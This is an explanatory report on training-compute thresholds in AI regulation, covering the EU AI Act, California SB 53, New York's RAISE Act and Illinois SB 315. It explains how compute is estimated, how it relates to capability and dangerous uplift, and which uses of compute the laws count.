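# Training-compute thresholds as a proxy for dangerous AI capability, and how the proxy drifts

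## What is a training-compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, set in a law or regulation, above which the model or its developer faces extra rules. The thresholds in use today are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy, or measurable substitute, to find models that could help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for those abilities before it exists, but a developer can estimate how much computation a training run will take before starting it.

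*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, traces the first working example of a training-compute threshold to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The European Union adopted its own threshold in 2024. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on "frontier" AI by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI. A frontier model ordinarily means one at or near the highest general capability of its time, but these three laws use compute as a proxy and define it as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

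### What the number counts

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would be the car's speed. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them running at full speed would need nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations.

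In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. When the first thresholds appeared, post-training took far less computation than pretraining, so an estimate for pretraining alone was close to the total for all training.

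A count of the compute used to train one model may miss capability gained through distillation or inference. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be much smaller. Inference means running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The operations this takes are called inference compute, and the inference compute a developer uses to serve its users does not count towards a training threshold.

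For a language model of the usual design, a short formula gives a good estimate of the computation in a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, N is the number active per token, which can be a small fraction of the total.

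The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. To make a prediction, the model runs a forward pass, in which it multiplies each active parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That takes two operations per parameter. Training then runs a backward pass to find out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The backward pass involves two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass. The first finds the adjustments to the parameters, and the second carries the error signal back to the previous layer. Together they add four operations per parameter, for a total of six. A finished model answering a question needs only the forward pass, so inference takes about 2N operations per token.

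Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and Meta pretrained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well short of the American threshold of 10^26, which a model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to pass. Running the model takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so a thousand-token answer uses about one part in 47 billion of the training compute. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about 2, so the compute used to run it would match the compute Meta used to pretrain it after Meta and everyone else running it had together processed about 47 trillion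 tokens, three times the training data.

### The legal lines

The table gives the main thresholds, with their status in December 2026.

| Law | Date | Line, in operations | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Notice to the government before development; reports on the security of the model and on safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
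| EU AI Act, Article 51 | June 2024 | More than 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk; duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | In force; same number after the 2026 amendments |
| California SB 1047 | August 2024 | More than 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | A written safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
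| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10^26 | A transparency report and incident reports; with revenue above $500 million, also a safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025, rewritten in 2026 | More than 10^26 | Much as in California, with a shorter deadline for incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | More than 10^26 | Much as in New York; with revenue above $500 million, also a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
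| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | 10^26, set by presidential decree | Duties to assess and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents | In force |

The American threshold is ten times the European one because it was meant for the next generation of models. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the European threshold of 10^25 covered models that already existed, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while the American threshold of 10^26 was roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4 and above every model known when the article appeared. The United States now has no federal threshold in force, though a proposal would set one at 10^25.

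The European threshold allows exceptions in both directions. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which would make it a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that the model will meet it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a large package of changes to the Act, became law in July, but the Commission's consolidated text from the end of that month marks no change to Article 51.

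California needed two attempts to enact a law with a training-compute threshold. Both houses passed the first bill, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version required a model to meet two tests, 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, and set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened a working group to develop a policy framework for such models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). California enacted SB 53 the following year.

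SB 53 replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Any developer that passes 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, giving basic information: a website, contact details, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A small company could therefore cross the compute threshold in California without having to test its model for dangerous abilities.

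New York moved towards the Californian pattern. The RAISE Act, as governor Kathy Hochul first signed it, used compute costs throughout. A&O Shearman's client note *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. The distillation provision would have covered small models trained from larger ones. The 2026 rewrite, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "frontier model" without a cost test or any mention of distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also replaced the compute-based test for a "large" developer with California's $500 million revenue test. New York gives developers 72 hours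 to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois copied the definition almost word for word. The governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027. From January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the company. All three state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run.

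### A filter or a verdict

A compute threshold can be used as a filter to select models for closer examination, with the decision about what to do with them based on the findings. It can also be used as a verdict, in which case any model above the threshold counts as too dangerous, whatever tests might show.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue firmly for the first use. They say regulators would ideally act on estimates of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but these estimates are still unreliable. Capabilities are easier to evaluate but are an imperfect proxy for risk, since harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. Training compute is a proxy for capabilities, so it tracks risk even less directly, and they call it "a very imperfect proxy" for risk. However, developers can measure it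 easily and forecast it early. They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter, that capability tests should be the main trigger for safety measures, and that nobody should use a compute figure to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

The enacted laws mostly follow this division of labour. Executive Order 14110 required notices and reports. The EU Act requires evaluation of the model, based on a presumption that can be rebutted. SB 53 includes the second stage, at least for large developers, whose frameworks must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Compute thresholds that serve as verdicts have so far only been proposed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions schemes with an upper limit on compute, beyond which no one could develop or deploy a model, with exceptions such as an international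 consortium working on safety.

How accurate the proxy has to be depends on how the threshold is used. If it is an upper limit that blocks a harmless model, no later step corrects the error. If it is a filter that selects models for further testing, the tests can show that a selected model is harmless. But a dangerous model below the threshold would still be missed, because only models above it are tested.

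### Two kinds of error, and drift

There are four possible outcomes when a rule sorts models by compute and the aim is to find dangerous ones.

| | Model has a dangerous capability | Model lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the line** | Correct coverage | Over-inclusion |
| **Below the line** | Under-inclusion | Correct omission |

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers models that lack the danger it is aimed at, and under-inclusive when it misses models that have it. A dangerous capability here means an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm. The American state laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without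 meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The European definition of systemic risk, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is wider and includes negative effects on public health, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". A rule that covers a given model could therefore be over-inclusive by the American definition but not by the European one.

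Compute thresholds miss some dangerous models from the start, because specialised scientific models can be dangerous with very little training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models for this sort of reason. The state laws have no comparable threshold. They cover only models trained on broad data for general use, so a specialised tool like MegaSyn would fall outside them even if its training had taken 10^27 operations.

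California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. For models below the compute threshold, the statute currently only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents.

Drift is change over time in the capability that developers can get from a given amount of training compute. Suppose that training a model to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided takes 10^26 operations at first, but only 10^25 three years later because methods have improved. A threshold of 10^26 would catch the earlier model but miss the later one, even if every developer counted its operations honestly and correctly.

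A fixed threshold can also become outdated because computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it, so ordinary models exceed a number that only exceptional ones once reached. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

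## Why would training compute indicate dangerous capability at all?

A compute threshold only makes sense if compute and danger rise together. That belief rests on three assumptions. More training compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. Models with lower loss do better at tasks in general. And models that do better in general also do better at dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers or helping somebody make a virus.

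*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses almost the same chain to defend thresholds, and acknowledges that every correlation in it is imperfect. Even small imperfections compound across the chain. If each of the three steps had a correlation of 0.8, which is high, and the errors at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and danger would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in danger between models.

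### From compute to pretraining loss

This is the best-established part of the chain. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each and fit a curve, which they call a scaling law. The best-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has this form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the formula for training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict the next word in a text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having limited data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues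 estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Since the exponents a and b are similar, a developer with ten times more compute gets the best results by multiplying both parameters and data by about 3.2, the square root of ten. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical models, one exactly at the European threshold and one exactly at the American threshold. Each has 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

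| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 289 billion | 913 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 18.3 trillion |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Loss that no model can avoid | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Total loss | 1.85 | 1.80 |

Ten times more compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss, but only 2.5% of the total loss. The probability that the model typically gives to the actual next token rises from 15.7% to 16.5%. Another tenfold increase would remove 29% of the remaining avoidable loss, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

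These figures extrapolate the curve a long way, since the largest models used to fit it had about 16 billion parameters. Hooker (2024) also points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that researchers have had trouble replicating scaling results, even for loss. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With those exponents, ten times more compute would remove about a third of the avoidable loss instead of 29%, which makes little difference here. A bigger limitation is that the constants describe one training method and one kind of data. Better methods change the constants, so the same compute achieves a lower loss later on.

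### From loss to general capability

It isn't obvious that a 2.5% fall in loss matters. Hooker argues that scaling laws have only held up for predicting loss, and that the results are often unclear when researchers try to predict performance on actual tasks. Heim and Koessler concede part of this. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although for several of those tasks the trend reversed at still larger sizes. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly.

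Some of that suddenness comes from the way people score tests. If a test uses ten-step problems and counts only correct final answers, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of them, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%. A smooth improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a jump in the score. Such jumps still matter to regulators, because a cyberattack also tends to work or fail as a whole.

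Combining many tests gives a steadier picture. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Their method, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the score climbs along an S-shaped curve as the gap widens. The method makes no use of training compute, yet capability turned out to rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

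capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes within each generation by the same recipe. k averaged 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so 0.39 is a bit more than a third of the gap between them. Ho and colleagues also fitted a relationship between capability and the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By that fit, a model that gains 0.39 units can complete tasks about four times longer.

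So a small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Across the three Llama generations, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, or 0.28 to 0.46 units for a tenfold increase in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Within each family, task length rose fairly steadily with compute but levelled off at the top.

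Comparing models within one family is the easiest test of compute as a proxy, since almost nothing else varies. But a regulator has to compare models from different developers, with different data and methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this kind of comparison with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and corrected them for guessing. Among models from the same period and the same developer, ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

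This effect is strong, but training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among ten major developers. In the full sample, nearly half of the variation remained unexplained even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for compute, release period and developer.

They also expressed that leftover variation as a difference in compute. Among the major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more training compute, after adjusting for developer and period. The European and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart. If the same spread held at that scale, an efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26. Compute also distinguished less well between large models than between small ones. In the larger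 half of the major developers' models, ten times more compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 in the smaller half.

Compute seems to be a better indicator of capability among the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of those models' performance to it. But developers seldom publish compute figures for their largest models, so the researchers relied on one website's estimates for many of them. Those estimates put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations, forty times the American threshold. When the researchers left the estimates out, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, which have led the field since, because they had no data on the compute this reasoning takes.

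A regulator may need to look at the best result somebody could get out of a given amount of compute, rather than at the average model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this ceiling as the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted it to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then checked it against models released over the next three months. The ceiling held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of new models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. The pretrained models scored far below the ceiling in mathematics but close to it on tests of knowledge, so compute set a fairly firm limit on what a model knew and a much looser one on how well later training could teach it to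 reason.

The relation between training compute and accuracy held steady over three months, but that is a short time, and the relation changes over longer periods. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones with the same training compute. Hacking is probably more like mathematics than a knowledge test, so it would be among the abilities for which the best performance at a given amount of compute changes over time.

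### From general capability to specific dangers

An AI model's skills are correlated, so a high general score is some evidence of its ability in hacking or biology. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared the order in which 15 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, where 1 would mean an identical order. These figures probably overstate the relationship somewhat, because models released years apart differ on almost any test.

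Even on ordinary tests, general capability doesn't always predict a model's score. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their general capability would suggest, and that several did worse on one involving images. Programming is close to hacking, so a developer that concentrates on programming could produce a model more dangerous than one would expect from its general score.

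Hacking is the clearest case for a link between training compute and dangerous capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on whether this restriction was justified. It looks separately at finding software flaws and at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), both of which an attacker needs.

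Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes a step up, with significant gains on simulated attacks that take many steps.

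The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of free use to the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The security startup AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Finding flaws may therefore require much less general capability than exploiting them.

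It is also unclear how much of the jump came from compute. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was in line with the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. That would support the case for thresholds. However, Epoch AI's graph plots its scores against release dates instead of training compute, so it can't show how much compute contributed.

The evidence from biology fits less well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety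 filters.

About 5.2% of participants with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. The models did best at guiding people through growing cells, where 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models were bad at choosing DNA fragments and often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

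So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial provides decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but little evidence about a modest effect or about the models of late 2026.

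Novices gained more from models in tests on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on a virology test rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A regulator who relied on such tests would conclude that the models were already giving beginners a lot of dangerous help, but the laboratory trial suggests that much of that help does not carry over to practical work. Participants in that trial could use GPT-4.5, among other models, and the estimates that Mertens and colleagues used would put its training compute far above both legal thresholds.

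Specialised biological models, such as the MegaSyn tool described earlier, can be dangerous without being generally capable. According to Heim and Koessler, biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, need roughly a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models.

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Hooker notes that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it by a factor of six and that many others were within a factor of ten, with no obvious change in how dangerous they were. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted for proteins could both work with such sequences without counting as biological models under the order.

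Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in general but were unsure about one for specialised biological tools. They say that data quality matters much more for these tools than for general-purpose models, and that researchers have not established scaling laws for them as they have for language models. Because the tools need so little compute, a threshold would also cover many developers. A compute threshold therefore needs a separate argument for each kind of model, and nobody has yet made a convincing one for biology.

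### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler nevertheless think that compute is the best available way to decide which general-purpose models to examine more closely. They base this partly on the chain above and partly on compute's practical advantages.

Training compute is easy to calculate. It is also easy to forecast, because a large training run takes so many chips and so much money that developers have to plan it in detail. A regulator can therefore ask for good security before there is a finished model to steal.

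Large amounts of compute are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and excluding salaries and experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most small companies. This protection weakens over time because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

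Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A company that rents out chips can see how heavily a customer uses them without looking at the customer's data or model design. Compute is hard to game, too. A developer could adjust a model to score lower on a particular benchmark while keeping it just as useful, but cutting training compute without changing anything else makes the model worse.

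Most of these advantages have nothing to do with danger. The electricity bill for a training run would share several of them. They are good reasons to prefer compute to other measures that track danger about equally well, and they justify tolerating some inaccuracy in a first filter. Heim and Koessler compare a compute threshold to the one in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform harmful.

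### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker thinks the relation between compute and risk is too unstable for even this. She led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, when she published her essay in 2024. Cohere made the same argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company had a commercial interest in the question, though its paper grants that compute can be measured and that outsiders can verify it.

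Hooker compares compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors give a baby extra care. A fixed number works there because the distribution of birth weights hardly changes from year to year. The relation between compute and performance keeps changing as developers find better data, training methods and designs. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She adds that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

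Her best-known examples are small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But the laws set their thresholds in operations, which also depend on the amount of training text, and Meta trained Llama on far more text. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 7 × 10^23, a roughly fivefold gap. The proxy still failed, and within a year, but by much less than the parameter counts suggest.

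Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. As she says, two models with equal compute can differ in risk because only one has had safety training, but a first filter doesn't have to tell them apart because the evaluations that follow can. Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms will weaken any fixed threshold, and they expected this to happen gradually enough for regulators to keep up.

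Other defenders focus more on the most advanced models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still the standard of comparison, accepts that small models sometimes beat larger ones. But it argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute mattered most among the top models supports this, though the doubts already mentioned about their estimates for those models still apply.

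Hooker's examples don't refute that argument, since none of her small models was the best in the world. But the argument supports watching whichever models use the most compute at a given time, while the laws set a fixed threshold. The EU AI Act has a fixed threshold too, but it also defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as models improve.

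## What counts as training compute, and how well can it be measured?

The 6ND formula gives the compute used in a single training run. Developers also use compute outside that run, for instance to generate artificial training text, let the model practise tasks, or train a larger model for the new one to learn from. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard for what to include, and noted that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run.

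In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Other uses of training compute have grown since then, so whether a law covers a model can now depend on which uses are counted.

### What the laws include

The preamble to the EU Act says that total training compute covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.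 According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026.

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes both integer and floating-point operations.

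| Use of compute | European guidelines | SB 53 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts, as the original training run |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Parameter updates in RL | Counts | Counts |
| Trial runs in RL | No mention, though the general rule seems to include them | Includes RL, with no separate mention of trials |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible | No mention |
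| Training the teacher in distillation | Need not count | No mention |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts in RL | Need not count | No mention |
| Experiments that only teach the developer something | Need not count | No mention |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | No mention |
| Training the separate models that a developer merges into one | Counts | No mention, unless merging is a "material modification" |

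Counting fine-tuning compute causes little trouble, because both laws include it and the amount is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of its pretraining compute.

The compute used to generate attempts at a task during reinforcement learning is harder to classify. For a model with N parameters, generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation adds a third to the compute used for updates. If the developer trains on only one attempt in eight, generation takes 16N operations for every 6N used for updates.

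Erben and colleagues give a far more extreme example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from that move took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They recommend counting such trials because the data they produce depends on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training a different model. The Commission took advice from the same pool of experts, but its guidelines don't mention RL trials by name.

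The guidelines are much more explicit about synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, because that may be impossible to distinguish from the rest of the public internet. Two developers could therefore train equally capable models on similar text and report different totals, because one generated the text privately and the other downloaded it. The difference can be substantial. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

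In distillation, the teacher's own training need not count toward the student's compute. If the teacher writes private training text for the student, the operations used to write it do count, under the rule on synthetic data. Epoch AI objects that the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn, so leaving it out understates the student's capability. But adding all of it would probably overstate that capability, and if one teacher had several students, the full amount would be added to each. Erben and colleagues also doubt that anyone could work out how much of the compute spent on such a helper model improves the training data. Both objections seem right to me as a matter of arithmetic, because no single number of operations can describe what passes from one model to another.

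Experiments need not count toward training compute if they improve the model only through what people learn from them, so an abandoned run usually does not count. But if the developer resumes training from a saved copy of the abandoned model, the earlier compute counts, because it helped produce the finished model's parameters.

### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion active parameters. A larger model, with 500 billion active parameters, generates 1.2 trillion tokens of the first model's training text, which the developer keeps private. The last two amounts in the table are assumed.

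| Use of compute | Calculation | Operations, in units of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 9 trillion tokens | 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) | 8.10 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens | 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^11 | 0.09 |
| RL updates on 500 billion tokens | 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) | 0.45 |
| RL trials, 2 trillion tokens | 2 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 0.60 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^12) | 1.20 |
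| Abandoned experiments | Assumed | 2.00 |
| Training the larger model | Assumed | 30.00 |

Pretraining alone comes to 8.1 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold of 10^25. Fine-tuning and all of the reinforcement learning (RL) raise the total to 9.2 × 10^24, and the synthetic text raises it to 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold. Leaving out the RL trials, which the guidelines don't mention, would lower the total to 9.8 × 10^24. Counting everything in the table would give 4.2 × 10^25, although the model's abilities are the same under every count.

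Measurement error makes the result even less certain. The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. At that margin, a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could belong to a model on either side of the threshold. Every total in the example except the largest falls in that range.

Providers have to estimate a model's training compute before the main pretraining run starts and keep tracking the total afterwards. The Commission treats everything the same provider later does to the model as part of one life cycle, so updates after release can push a model over the threshold.

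### The 10^23 indicator and the one-third rule

The guidelines also use training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, a classification that brings duties to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Training compute above 10^23 operations indicates that a model is general-purpose if the model can also generate language, or produce images or video from text.

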